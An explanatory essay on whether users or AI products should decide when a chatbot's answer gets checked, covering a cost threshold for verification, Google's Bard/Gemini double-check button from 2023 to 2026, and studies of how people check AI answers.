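# Who should decide when an AI's answer gets checked: the user or the system

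## What verification costs, what it saves and who can start it

Chatbots, AI search tools and coding agents run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and build an answer by repeatedly predicting what plausibly comes next. People use them to look up facts, summarise contracts, write software and draft court filings. Some of the answers are wrong. A brief might cite a case that no court decided, or a summary might give a figure that isn't in the document. Developers cannot yet prevent every such error, so people who rely on the answers have to check some of them, which takes up some of the time the tool saved. Either the user decides which answers to check, and has to think to ask, or the product decides and starts the check itself.

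### Why a wrong answer looks like a right one

Readers judge unfamiliar work partly by its form, so they are more likely to check a memo that is vague and badly organised. But language models write orderly prose even when the content is wrong. In *Queue & AI*, a mathematical study of offices that work from AI drafts, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) count clear writing among the signals of quality that AI has altered.

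*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) shows that AI answers can get worse without looking worse. Thirty-eight language models answered sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer, both as written and with an irrelevant passage added. The passage cut the share of correct answers by about 12 percentage points. Where the prompt asked for an explanation, the share of responses with correct reasoning fell from 58% to 46%, but the share whose final answer followed from the stated reasoning barely changed, from 85.9% to 84.6%. The models also wrote explanations about as often as before. A reader who checked the answers for internal consistency would therefore have noticed almost no decline. Asking the models how hard the problems were would also have misled the reader, because they rated the problems with the added passage as easier. These were exam problems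 with a planted distraction, so the size of the drop probably does not carry over to everyday questions.

Smyth (2024) tested users on multiple-choice and short-answer questions in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* and found that they overestimated how accurate the models' answers were. Longer explanations raised users' confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting a wrong AI answer and underreliance as rejecting a right one. It warns that underreliance, which is less studied, can do as much harm.

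### What counts as a check, and four ways to start one

Verification, or a check, means comparing an AI's output with something other than that output: a source, a test, a second model or a person. Rereading the answer more slowly does not count. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings. One compares the draft with the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. Only the first analyst checked the draft, though both may have read it carefully. Research on lying supports this distinction. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, work from the principle that people detect deception most accurately when they compare what someone said with outside evidence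 or with what they already know.

A trigger is whatever starts a check. A user-triggered check happens only if the user requests it, by pressing a button beside the answer, or does it themselves, by opening the page the answer cites. With a cue, the product displays a confidence score or colours a doubtful sentence, but leaves any checking to the user. A system-triggered check starts when the product's own rule or model marks an answer as needing one. An always-on check runs on every output, as an automated test suite does on each change to a program, so nobody has to decide when to check.

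Any trigger can miss, letting a wrong answer go out unchecked, or start a needless check on a right answer. An always-on check has no misses in this sense, but it can still fail to detect an error, and most of its checks are needless if most answers are right.

### When a check pays

A check is worth running when the loss it prevents, on average, exceeds what it costs. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that the check catches the error, L the loss from an uncaught error and c the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it is c + p × (1 − d) × L, because some errors slip past. The check comes out ahead when

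p × d × L > c

or, put as a threshold, when p is greater than c ÷ (d × L).

In 1986 the statistician W. E. Deming proposed a similar rule for factories that receive parts from suppliers. As Baudin (2017) explains in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, the factory should inspect every part if the share of defective ones exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and otherwise inspect none. Bartolucci and Vivo derive the same threshold for people who review AI drafts. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) has a version for software that reads figures off financial documents. It replaces d with the chance that a figure is still wrong after a person has reviewed it, which allows for errors that the reviewer introduces. If that chance and the ratio c ÷ L add up to 1 or more, review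 never saves more than it costs, however doubtful the reading.

The threshold falls as L rises, so no single level of confidence suits every use. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and catches 80% of errors. If an uncaught error takes 50 minutes to fix, checking saves time on average once the chance of error exceeds 12.5%. If the error takes 5,000 minutes to fix, that threshold drops to about one in 800. If it takes only 5 minutes, checking never saves time.

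Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong. Each error that gets through costs L = 50, each check costs c = 5, and a check catches a wrong answer with probability d = 0.8. Never checking lets all 10 errors through and costs 500. Checking everything costs 600, with 500 for the checks and 100 for the two errors they miss on average. Checking a random half costs 550. A trigger that fires on 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones costs 310, with 130 for 26 checks and 180 for the average of 3.6 errors that get through.

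| Policy | Checks run | Errors that get through | Total cost if c = 5 | Total cost if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0 | 10 | 500 | 500 |
| Check everything | 100 | 2 | 600 | 200 |
| Check a random half | 50 | 6 | 550 | 350 |
| Use the trigger | 26 | 3.6 | 310 | 206 |

The random half does worse than no checking because each random check costs 5 and saves, on average, only 0.1 × 0.8 × 50 = 4. It loses half as much as checking every answer, since it involves half as many checks. Deming's criterion, as Papadakis describes it, calls for inspecting either everything or nothing because, if nobody can tell the items apart, a mixture never beats the better of the two extremes. The trigger does better because it roughly separates wrong answers from right ones. A check saves an average of about 12 on the 26 answers it flags, 8 of which are wrong, and would save a little over 1 on the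 other 74, 2 of which are wrong.

That last figure explains the final column. When a check costs 1 instead of 5, even the unflagged answers are just worth checking, and always-on beats the trigger by 200 to 206. With these numbers the trigger is the cheapest policy while a check costs between roughly 1.1 and 12.3. Below that range it is better to check everything, and above it nothing. High stakes push the same way as cheap checks. If an uncaught error costs 500 and a check still costs 5, always-on comes to 1,500 and the trigger to 1,930, because the extra errors that the trigger lets through now outweigh the checks that it saves. (The sums treat the trigger itself as free, which flatters it slightly.)

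In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much checking a usable signal can save. Four models did six kinds of document work that are routine at financial firms. When the tool stated no confidence in its answers, a reviewer had no basis for skipping any and had to inspect 100% of the output. When it cited its sources and stated a confidence for each item, that share fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within the study's 1% limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. Adding a second pass, in which the tool compared its output with the source document, lowered the share only to 44%. This took 2.3 times as long as the plain version and kept errors within the limit in 16 of 20 set-ups. On summaries of real filings, however, stated confidence separated right items from wrong ones barely better than chance.

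In practice, the decision-maker has to estimate these quantities, and even p takes many checks to estimate. In an example of Lijo's, a defect takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with if it escapes, so checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. To be 95% confident that a model is that good, someone has to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no defects. Underestimating p can let errors through. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs and told it that the drafting model's error rate was a tenth of the true rate. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. This result comes from one AI model working to costs stated in its prompt, so it does not transfer directly to people.

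The burden of a check also changes with the workload. Bartolucci and Vivo treat reviewers' attention as a resource shared by a queue of waiting tasks, so five minutes spent on one draft delays all the others. In one of their calculations, a shift towards riskier drafts made attention so scarce that the chance of error at which a review became worthwhile rose from about 11% to 33%. Their reviewers accept more drafts unchecked because that is the sensible response to a long queue, not because they are lazy or complacent, and they do so just when more of the drafts are bad.

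### The argument from suspicion

The argument against leaving checks to users is that they will tend not to ask about the answers that most need checking. To ask for a check, a user has to suspect an error, which requires either knowledge of the subject or some signal that the answer is off. A fluent error gives no signal, and people usually ask questions because they lack the knowledge. In the worked example, the cost is 500 for a user who never suspects anything, and higher for a user whose suspicions are unrelated to the errors.

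The best support for the claim that suspicion needs a prompt comes from truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine developed to explain why people are so bad at spotting lies. Levine's *When to believe lies* reports that when experimenters ask people to sort truths from lies, the average score is 54%, barely better than guessing. According to the theory, people outside the laboratory, where nobody asks them to judge, simply believe what they hear until something prompts them to consider that it might be false. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, gives the example of research assistants who pose as fellow participants in psychology experiments. The real participants almost never suspect them, so the detection rate is near zero. Levine uses "trigger" to mean a stimulus that makes a person doubtful. The trigger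 of a check is a broader term, since software can start a check when nobody is in doubt.

Truth-default theory treats believing by default as reasonable, because most people are honest most of the time and a society that questioned every statement would get nothing done. That reasoning may not apply to machines, which have no intention to deceive and may be wrong at quite different rates from one task to the next. Levine's *Automated Trust* (2026), which begins with students who handed in references an AI had invented, explicitly extends the theory to machines, but it is an essay rather than an experiment. Levine and a co-author also compared truth-default theory with a rival, the adaptive lie detector account, which holds that people have no default and weigh whatever information they have by how much it seems to reveal. Which theory is right hardly matters here. A fluent error gives no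 sign that it is wrong, so a person who weighs the available evidence will accept it as readily as a person who believes by default.

Levine's account of the lie-detection experiments suggests that a standing warning that AI makes mistakes would not help much. Forewarning people about deception made them somewhat less inclined to believe, but they still leaned towards belief. Suspicion made them better at recognising lies and worse at recognising truths, and the gains and losses cancelled out. If AI warnings follow the same pattern, a blanket warning would replace some overreliance with underreliance. Users need to be suspicious of the wrong answers in particular, and a notice that appears under every answer cannot help them identify those.

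Experience may not fix the problem either. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. They find out how good the AI is only when they verify, and accepting unchecked answers leaves them with a noisier and more favourable impression of it. This difference is an assumption of the model, but Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found experimental evidence for something close to it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people learned to discount an always-wrong assistant only when the experimenters showed them the correct answers.

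The weakest step is the first, that users must be suspicious to ask for a check. An accountant can check every figure against the ledger without suspecting the bookkeeper of fraud. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that checking a chatbot can likewise be a habit, separate from how far the user trusts it, because cross-checking a fact in conversation is quick. That seems right, and it means that some users will catch errors they had no reason to suspect. But a habit of checking everything is an always-on check that relies on the user's attention and incurs c every time. The habit makes sense for a lawyer's citations, but for most of what people ask a chatbot, c is too high or L too low for it to last.

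### What only the user knows

The best argument for leaving the decision with users is about L, the harm an error does, whereas the argument from suspicion is about p, the chance of error. A product has the user's question but usually not the purpose of the answer. A novelist and a nurse can type the same question about a lethal dose, and an error that does the novelist no harm could kill the nurse's patient. Lijo sets no standard value for the harm of an error, because a wrong figure in a board memo and a wrong colour on a slide differ in seriousness, and instead reports the value at which the decision changes. Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes on each job, but three more jobs in every hundred go out with an error. The tool is worth using if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with, and the people who will use the work can judge whether it does.

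Google gave a related reason in 2023 for not checking every answer from its chatbot Bard. Jack Krawczyk, a senior director of product, told Newton and Schiffer's newsletter that such checks are often unnecessary because people also use the chatbot for things like poems and emails. A product that misjudges the stakes will check poems and may skip an answer about a medication dose.

This argument is limited because people do not always know how much harm an error would do. Baudin makes the same complaint about Deming's formula, since the cost of accepting a bad part is mostly damage to a reputation, which is hard to quantify. Knowing the stakes also does not show which answer is wrong. Still, the two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Users have to be suspicious to pick out a bad answer, but they can say at the outset that the figures are going to the board without suspecting anything.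 The user can therefore supply L before the product has produced anything, and the product can then use whatever information it has about p.

### Pilots, calendars and the choice to act, ask or wait

Engineers who design cockpits and control rooms have argued for decades over who should switch automation on. In adaptable automation, the operator sets the level, as a pilot does with an autopilot (the example in *What to Automate*, 2013). In adaptive automation, the system changes the level. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists what such a system can respond to: critical events, the operator's performance, the operator's physiology, a model of the operator's thinking, or some combination. Engineers call the power to make the switch invocation authority. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* notes that designers can give it to the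 person, the computer, or both, with each suggesting changes for the other to approve. A cue on a chatbot's answer is a simple form of shared authority, in which the computer suggests and the person decides.

*Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System for Invoking Automation* (2006) compared people who turned automation on themselves with people whose system turned it on in response to their brain activity. Those with manual control did worse on a resource-management task and reported a heavier workload. Deciding when to call for help is itself a task that competes with the others. The automation did work for the operator but did not check anything, so the parallel with user-triggered checks is loose.

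The computer scientist Eric Horvitz turned the question into a calculation in 1999. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a program that read incoming email in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar, ask the user or do nothing. Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes: acting when the user wants the service, acting when the user does not, and holding back in either case. The program should act when the expected value of acting is higher. Let H be the harm of acting when the user did not want it, compared with holding back, and B the benefit of acting when the user did. The two options break even at the probability

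p* = H ÷ (H + B)

When deciding whether to check an answer, the user or system doesn't know whether it is wrong. Checking a correct answer does harm c, and checking a wrong one brings a benefit of d × L − c. Substituting these values gives p* = c ÷ (d × L), the threshold from the cost rule.

The system can also ask before acting. People mind an unwanted question less than an unwanted action, but when they want the action, they would rather have it straight away than be asked first. This typically gives two thresholds: the system does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. Asking works better for scheduling meetings than for checking answers, because LookOut's users knew whether they wanted a meeting, while a user asked "Shall I check this?" by a chatbot cannot tell whether the answer is wrong. Asking what the answer is for would get a more useful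 reply. LookOut could take in that kind of information, since users could replace its default values for the outcomes with their own or simply set the two thresholds by hand.

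## Google's double-check button, 2023 to 2026

From 2023, users of Google's chatbot Bard could choose to compare an answer with the web by pressing a button under it. Google renamed the chatbot Gemini in February 2024 and kept the button.

### What a press of the button did

Bard came out in early 2023 with a simple version of the button called "Google It", which sent the user's query to Google Search. Google added more suggested search topics in April, according to its *Release Notes* (2026). The user still had to read the results, compare them with Bard's answer and decide which was right. Casey Newton, who reviewed the feature for Newton and Schiffer's newsletter, Platformer, thought it made getting a second opinion only slightly faster.

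On 19 September 2023 Google automated part of the comparison between Bard's answers and web content. Pinsky (2023) announced in *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services* that when a user clicked the "G" icon, Bard would read its answer and look for web content that supported it. According to Axios' *Google's Bard launches fact-check features as AI race continues* (2023), it did so line by line. When Bard could evaluate a statement, it highlighted the text, and the user could click the highlight to see what Search had found.

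The key below follows Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, a help page, as it stood in March 2026. The colours meant the same in May 2024. (At the launch, Newton described the orange as brown.)

| Highlight | What Google Search had found | What the user still had to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Content that was probably similar to the statement | Whether that content was right |
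| Orange | Content that probably differed, or nothing relevant | Whether anything contradicted the statement, and which side was right |
| None | Too little to go on, or the statement wasn't meant as fact | Which of the two it was |

A green highlight shows only that a web page matches the statement, so a common mistake can be highlighted too. The link doesn't show where the answer came from, because Bard wrote the answer first and looked for matching pages afterwards. Google warned users not to treat those pages as Bard's sources.

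Newton asked Bard about the history of the band Radiohead and pressed the button. Many sentences turned green, and these matched what he already knew. A sentence crediting the band with six Grammy Awards and nine Brit Awards turned brown, and hovering over it brought up search results that contradicted it. Radiohead has never won a Brit. The button caught an error that looked just like the correct sentences around it, but Newton pressed it because he was reviewing the feature. Most readers would not find nine Brit Awards suspicious for a famous British band.

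Newton found that after pressing the button, users often still needed to open the cited pages to make sure that Bard had interpreted them correctly. Jack Krawczyk, the Google product director, told Newton that the company may have created the first language model that "admits it has made a mistake", but users saw that admission only if they pressed the button.

### What the button skipped

The check skipped code and tables, and Google did not offer it on answers made with connected apps such as Gmail. These exclusions make sense for a check that relies on web search, which can't show whether a program runs or what is in someone's inbox. But such outputs go wrong too. Newton had corresponded with a friend for 20 years, but when asked for the friend's oldest email, Bard returned one from 2021. When Newton asked which messages might need a prompt reply, Bard picked out spam about printer ink.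 Newton noted that these answers had no double-check button.

In February 2024, Google began letting paying subscribers edit and run Python code inside Gemini, and it gave verifying the code as one of the reasons. As with the double-check button, the user had to start the check.

Web search also does little to help check a chatbot's analysis of the user's own data. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for this purpose, modelled on Gemini's button. The user enters claims about visits to a website and presses a button, and the software checks them against the visit records and shows its calculation steps. In an experiment with 90 people, the researchers planted errors in some of the claims. Participants who could see the steps rated the wrong claims as less accurate than participants who saw program code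 or no explanation. The explanations came with the claims, so the experiment did not test whether people would have asked for them.

### How well the colours picked out errors

Sametinger, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, tested the button's highlights on a subject where mistakes can injure people. In June 2024 they asked Gemini about precautions, storage, side effects and interactions for 20 oral cancer drugs. They asked each question three times and got 231 answers and nine refusals. Pressing the button on every answer produced 1,842 green highlights and 305 orange ones. The researchers could grade 1,170 of these highlights against fact sheets from a German university hospital.

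Of the 985 green statements they graded, 981 were true and four were false. All 185 orange statements were true, so a patient who trusted the colours would have doubted all of them and accepted the four false green ones.

Four errors are too few to establish how often the button missed one, and some of the four may not be clear mistakes. The study also covered Microsoft's Copilot, and one of the chatbots advised patients to refrigerate the drug trametinib. This matched the drug's American label, but the European label specified room temperature, and the researchers graded answers against the German fact sheets.

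None of the 185 orange statements that the fact sheets covered was false. If orange meant a likely mistake, as Newton thought, many of them should have been. The result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.6%, or somewhat more because the researchers repeated each question. These true statements were probably orange because the button used that colour for statements with no close match on the web as well as for those the web contradicted. Errors may have been more common among the other 120 orange highlights, which the fact sheets didn't cover.

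For a question about cancer drugs, the colours would not have saved a careful reader much work. Four errors in 985 green statements is a rate of about one in 250. If the harm from an uncaught error is 1,000 times the trouble of checking, that rate is well above the one-in-800 threshold from the previous section, so the patient should take the green statements to a pharmacist too.

### Krawczyk's reason for waiting to be asked

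Newton asked why Google didn't run the check before it showed an answer. Krawczyk's reply about poems and emails is a good argument against checking every output, since a web search on the lines of a new poem takes time and is unlikely to find anything useful. But leaving the choice to users also requires that they choose better than the product would, and nothing in Krawczyk's reply, as Newton reported it, supports this.

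Google already had some means of making the distinction that Krawczyk's examples call for, between a factual statement and a line of verse, because the button left text unhighlighted if it wasn't meant as fact. Bard could also act on a similar judgement without being asked. In June 2023, three months before the new button, Google updated Bard to detect prompts that called for computation and run code in the background. A user who asked how often a number appeared in a data set didn't have to doubt Bard's counting before it ran code. The code helped produce the answer rather than check a finished one, but the system decided when to run it.

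A variation on the previous section's worked example quantifies the gap in the argument. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are poems and emails that need no check, and the other 40 are factual, with 10 of them wrong. As before, a check costs 5 and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error costs 50. The total cost is 600 for checking all 100 answers and 500 for checking none, so Krawczyk is right about that, but checking only the 40 factual answers lowers the total to 300.

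If the user decides when to check, and can tell factual answers from poems but not right answers from wrong ones, each press on a factual answer reduces the total loss by 5 on average. Ten presses reduce it to 450, and reaching 300 takes 40. Only a user who could pick out the 10 wrong answers would reduce it to 150.

Sorting requests by type is cruder than this example suggests, since an email may contain a date or a price that matters. Krawczyk's own story was about a swordfish dinner that left the whole house smelling. Bard first suggested cleaning the kitchen thoroughly, but the double-check indicated that this would not work and that bowls of baking soda might. A rule based on request type would have checked the answer because the question was factual, even though a mistake would have done little harm. This supports giving users a say because they know the stakes, which is a different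 argument from Krawczyk's.

The orange highlights are a better reason for having a button than the one Krawczyk gave. The answers that Sametinger and colleagues collected averaged 1.3 orange highlights each, and every highlight they could grade marked a true statement. If Google had run the same check on all factual answers, people who had never asked for a check would have seen these false alarms, and many would have learned to ignore the colour or to distrust good answers. That is a strong reason not to display a check of this quality automatically. However, Google could have responded by showing only outright contradictions, and users who press the button still get the same false alarms.

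Newton closed the review with the hope that more of this work would fall on the tools themselves, without users always having to ask.

### From a button under the answer to a missing help section

Google at first made the check easier to get. In February 2024 it extended the feature from English to most of the languages that Bard supported. In Google's May 2024 instructions, the button was directly under the answer. In March 2025 Google listed the feature among Gemini's safeguards as "Built-in fact checking", although users still had to tap an icon to start it. By March 2026 they had to open the "More" menu and choose "Double-check response", which added a step and made the check easier to overlook.

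When Sametinger and colleagues tested Gemini in June 2024, it gave no sources until they pressed the button, which then linked to 120 websites. Copilot cited sources in its answers. In July 2024 Google began adding links to related content at the ends of paragraphs in Gemini's answers. Gemini now found relevant pages unprompted, which was part of what Newton had hoped for, but users still had to press the button or read the pages themselves to compare them with the answer.

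By 31 May 2026 Google had rewritten the help page. The new version, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, covers only the links that come with some answers. Google removed the instructions for double-checking and a warning that Gemini can be wrong even when it shows sources. The instructions were still missing on 23 October.

Google gave no reason on the page, and its release notes up to 29 July 2026 have no entry about a removal. The company launched a redesigned Gemini app on 19 May, between the two versions of the help page, but the timing alone does not show that the two changes are related. The button may still exist. In November 2026, Law and colleagues described a "Double-check response" option that Gemini's web app offered on certain responses, with doubtful claims in red, though they may have been describing an earlier version of the app.

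It is just as hard to tell how much people used the button. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use the app each month, but neither the release notes nor the help pages include a count of presses. Participants in a design workshop described in *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025) liked the button and found it useful for recognising invented answers, and the researchers built a similar feature into their own tool. But approval in a workshop is weak evidence of use, because the organisers have already drawn attention to the button. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) found that about 75% of those who answered a survey question on checking said they did it at least some of the time, but that figure covers checks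 of every kind.

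## What people do when checking is left to them

Logs of the pages people open while viewing an AI's answer are better evidence of checking than surveys are. Surveys depend on what people remember and will admit to, and respondents can mean very different things by "checking". Mert Yazan, Frederik Situmeang and Suzan Verberne collected such logs from 199 people for *The Decision to Verify*.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

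Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the page. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and linked to its sources. It was right on three questions, chosen at random, and wrong on the rest. One question asked which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, which lived in Nepal and northern India in the late nineteenth century, and the wrong one was the Anopheles mosquito, which spreads disease but does not eat people. Participants had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and then name the option the chatbot had picked, which showed whether they had read its answer.

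A "Web Search" button below the chatbot opened Google's results for the question, and participants could also use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the address of each page they opened. The researchers counted ordinary web pages separately from AI sources, such as other chatbots and AI summaries in search results.

Someone who checked every wrong answer and no others would have looked up three of the six. Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54, about a quarter, for only some.

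Yazan and colleagues then estimated which factors predicted whether a participant would open at least one ordinary web page for a given question. In the table below, a positive coefficient means the factor went with more visits, and a negative one with fewer. The p-value is the chance of getting a coefficient at least that far from zero if the factor made no difference.

| Factor | Coefficient | p-value |
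|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's answer was right | 0.02 | .922 |
| General trust in chatbots | −2.72 | below .001 |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | 0.41 | .007 |
| Feeling of familiarity with the topic | −0.29 | .116 |
| Familiarity with AI terms | 0.58 | .201 |
| Friendly chatbot instead of a neutral one | −0.59 | .502 |

People were about as likely to look up a right answer as a wrong one. This amounts to checking at random, one of the policies in the first section's worked example. Participants opened an ordinary page for about 55% of the questions. Checking a random 55% of the example's 100 answers would cost 555, compared with 500 for never checking.

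People may still have some sense of when an answer is wrong. Within the margin of error, the odds that they look up an answer could be up to about 1.6 times as high when it is wrong as when it is right. At that upper limit, someone who looks up half of all answers would look up 56% of the wrong ones and 44% of the right ones. But only the 54 people who looked up some answers but not others could show such a difference, so across the whole group it would be about three percentage points.

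The researchers had also edited the right and wrong answers to have similar structures, so participants couldn't tell from an answer's form whether it was right. The argument from suspicion describes this situation. People may be better at deciding when to check if they have some sign of whether an answer is right. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw the AI's uncertainty about its answer as a whole consulted outside sources less when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

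When participants thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, they opened more pages and were much more likely to reject its answer. This helped them when the chatbot was wrong and hurt them when it was right. Overall, participants who rated the questions as harder for the chatbot were slightly less accurate.

### Trust, and which way the link runs

Trust had by far the largest coefficient. Someone who scored a little over a point higher on the seven-point trust scale than an otherwise similar person had about one-fifteenth the odds of opening a page. One participant, who used ChatGPT throughout the day, admitted to trusting it more or less blindly.

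However, the researchers measured trust only after participants had answered the six questions. Participants who checked the answers and repeatedly found pages that contradicted the chatbot would presumably report less trust in chatbots by the end. Part of the link may therefore exist because checking lowered trust. The difficulty ratings have the same weakness, since participants also gave them after answering.

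Aung Pyae found no such link in *Verification Without Distrust*, a survey of 153 frequent chatbot users. The correlation between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them before acting was 0.01. The survey is weaker evidence than the logs because it measured trust and checking with one question each, and most respondents were students, many of them in computing or engineering. When Pyae dropped five people who had given the same response to every item, the correlation moved to −0.12, which is still compatible with zero but shows that a few respondents can shift the figure. The logs are good evidence that trusting people check less, but they don't establish that lowering someone's trust would make that person check more. Even if it did, the extra checks would fall on right and wrong answers alike.

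### Looking things up did not make people more accurate

The number of ordinary web pages a participant opened for a question did not predict whether they answered it correctly (coefficient −0.03, p = .663). This weakens the case for user-triggered checks as much as the finding about timing does, because a check has to catch errors to be useful, whenever it happens.

Yazan and colleagues blame anchoring. Participants saw the chatbot's answer first, and many treated a single page that agreed with it as confirmation. The choice of questions probably matters too. The researchers wanted questions that chatbots get wrong, and chatbots tended to get them wrong because web sources conflict. For each question's wrong answer, they used the most common misleading answer in the search results. One question asked which non-primate animals were first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Studies showed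 this in bottlenose dolphins in 2001 and in Asian elephants in 2006, but the elephant study became more famous, and several websites call it the first. A participant who doubted the chatbot's answer of "Asian elephants" and searched the web could easily have found a page that agreed with it.

For these questions, the cost rule's d (the chance that a check catches the error) was low. A product that searched the web automatically would have found the same misleading pages. Checking should work much better for an invented court case or a misquoted figure, because looking up the source shows whether the answer is right.

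Visits to AI sources did predict accuracy (0.20, p = .008), and the researchers suggest consulting a second AI tool as an alternative to web search, but their own breakdown gives two reasons for caution. First, people who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more of them, so some other trait of those people may explain the difference. Second, the advantage was clear only when the original chatbot was right, so people seem to have gained more reassurance about good answers from a second AI than help in spotting bad ones.

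Several features of the experiment probably raised the amount of checking. Participants earned £12.50 an hour plus a 10p accuracy bonus per question, had a search button on every page and knew that the extension was recording them. Most people who began the survey gave up after reading about the extension, so those who stayed may be unusual. Some of them may also have searched in another browser to avoid being recorded. It is hard to imagine 41% of ordinary users looking up six trivia answers in a row. The split between people who always check and people who never do may also be less sharp over weeks of varied use than over six similar questions in one sitting.

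### The reasons people give

People usually say they check some answers but not others. After the experiment, 115 of Yazan's participants said they checked under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. But only 54 participants opened ordinary web pages some of the time, so at least 61 of those 115 had opened them either every time or never. Some of the 61 may have varied their checking in other ways, such as by questioning the chatbot, but many seem to have described a rule they did not follow.

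Two surveys measured how often people say they check AI answers. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used chatbots, 38% said they always verify the answers, 51% said it depends and 11% said never. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, asked a similar question of 1,000 American adults who use AI at least monthly. Only 14 (1.4%) said always, 39 said never and the rest were somewhere in between. Ryser and colleagues recruited through a university, LinkedIn and email, which may have brought in careful readers, but the gap between 38% and 1.4% suggests that "always" shouldn't be taken literally. Some of Ryser's respondents said both that they always verify and that they rely on AI summaries without questioning them.

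High stakes are a common reason for checking an AI's answer. A quarter of Ryser's participants said they decided based on the likely consequences of an error, checking an essay for a university course but not a piece of general knowledge. In the American survey, 38.9% said they double-check when the subject is important or high-stakes, 52.2% check before sharing information with others, and 58.5% want to be sure for their own sake. Pyae's respondents most often said they always verify facts (68%) and numbers (52%), while fewer said this about creative ideas (37%).

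These answers support the earlier argument that users know the stakes and can act on them even when they don't suspect an error, though the people answering were describing their own good habits.

Others check when something seems off. One of Ryser's participants checks only if an answer seems "wrong or unclear", and another follows a gut feeling. This works only when the error is noticeable. About 14% of the participants were unsure whether they had ever received a made-up answer, and one of them hadn't noticed any but couldn't rule it out. Anyone who checks only answers that look odd can't rule it out either.

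In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) asked 16 academic researchers to think aloud while spending half an hour on a task from their own work, using an AI tool of their choice. The participants did not know that the study was about checking. They went to the source when an answer clashed with something they knew, when it made a bold claim without a reference, or when a summary didn't sound like the paper's authors. One participant noticed that the AI had merged two items from a list.

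Most of those clues are available only to someone who knows the subject. People say they are more careful when they know less. One of Ryser's participants reported being more likely to verify an answer the less they could judge it from their own knowledge, and two of the 16 academics thought it especially risky to take an answer at face value on an unfamiliar topic. But the academics often did the reverse. Experts noticed small discrepancies and followed them up, while people new to a topic frequently checked nothing. Participants who asked for summaries checked some details of papers they already knew and often accepted summaries of papers they had never read. One participant said a term was presumably useful because they had never heard of it.

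Feeling knowledgeable about a topic is different from knowing about it, and may be worse than knowing nothing. In Yazan's experiment, people who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to go along with the chatbot when it was wrong.

The academics also weighed the effort of a check against its value, much as under the cost rule. Six noticed an inaccuracy and let it pass without looking further. One saw that the AI had written "GPT-4" where the paper said "GPT-4v" and decided that it made no difference to the task, but did check where a data set came from because the project depended on it. Leaving some errors alone is sensible if the user has judged the stakes correctly.

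Putting off the check is riskier. Six participants planned to verify the information later, when they put it into a thesis or an article. Waiting saves effort on material that never gets used, but the writer has to remember, weeks later, which sentences in their notes came from a chatbot and still need checking. Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out that the later check may never happen.

A successful check could also lead people to stop checking. One participant, who had received false quotations from the AI before, looked up a quotation in the source paper, found it in two separate parts, and then accepted the next two quotations without checking them. One correct quotation is only weak evidence that the others are correct.

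Two of the 16 participants used Gemini, and neither used its double-check feature. Two people are too few to estimate how often the feature is used, though these were academics doing research tasks, whom one would expect to want it. Thinking aloud also captures only the decisions people are aware of making, and most decisions not to check are probably too quick to mention.

### Checks in everyday conversations

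Records of ordinary use avoid the artificial questions and the search button, but they cover only what people type into the chat. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations of several exchanges each with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in January 2026. A Claude model labelled each conversation for 11 user behaviours that Anthropic regards as signs of skilled use. The rarest, found in 8.7% of the conversations, was checking facts and claims that mattered.

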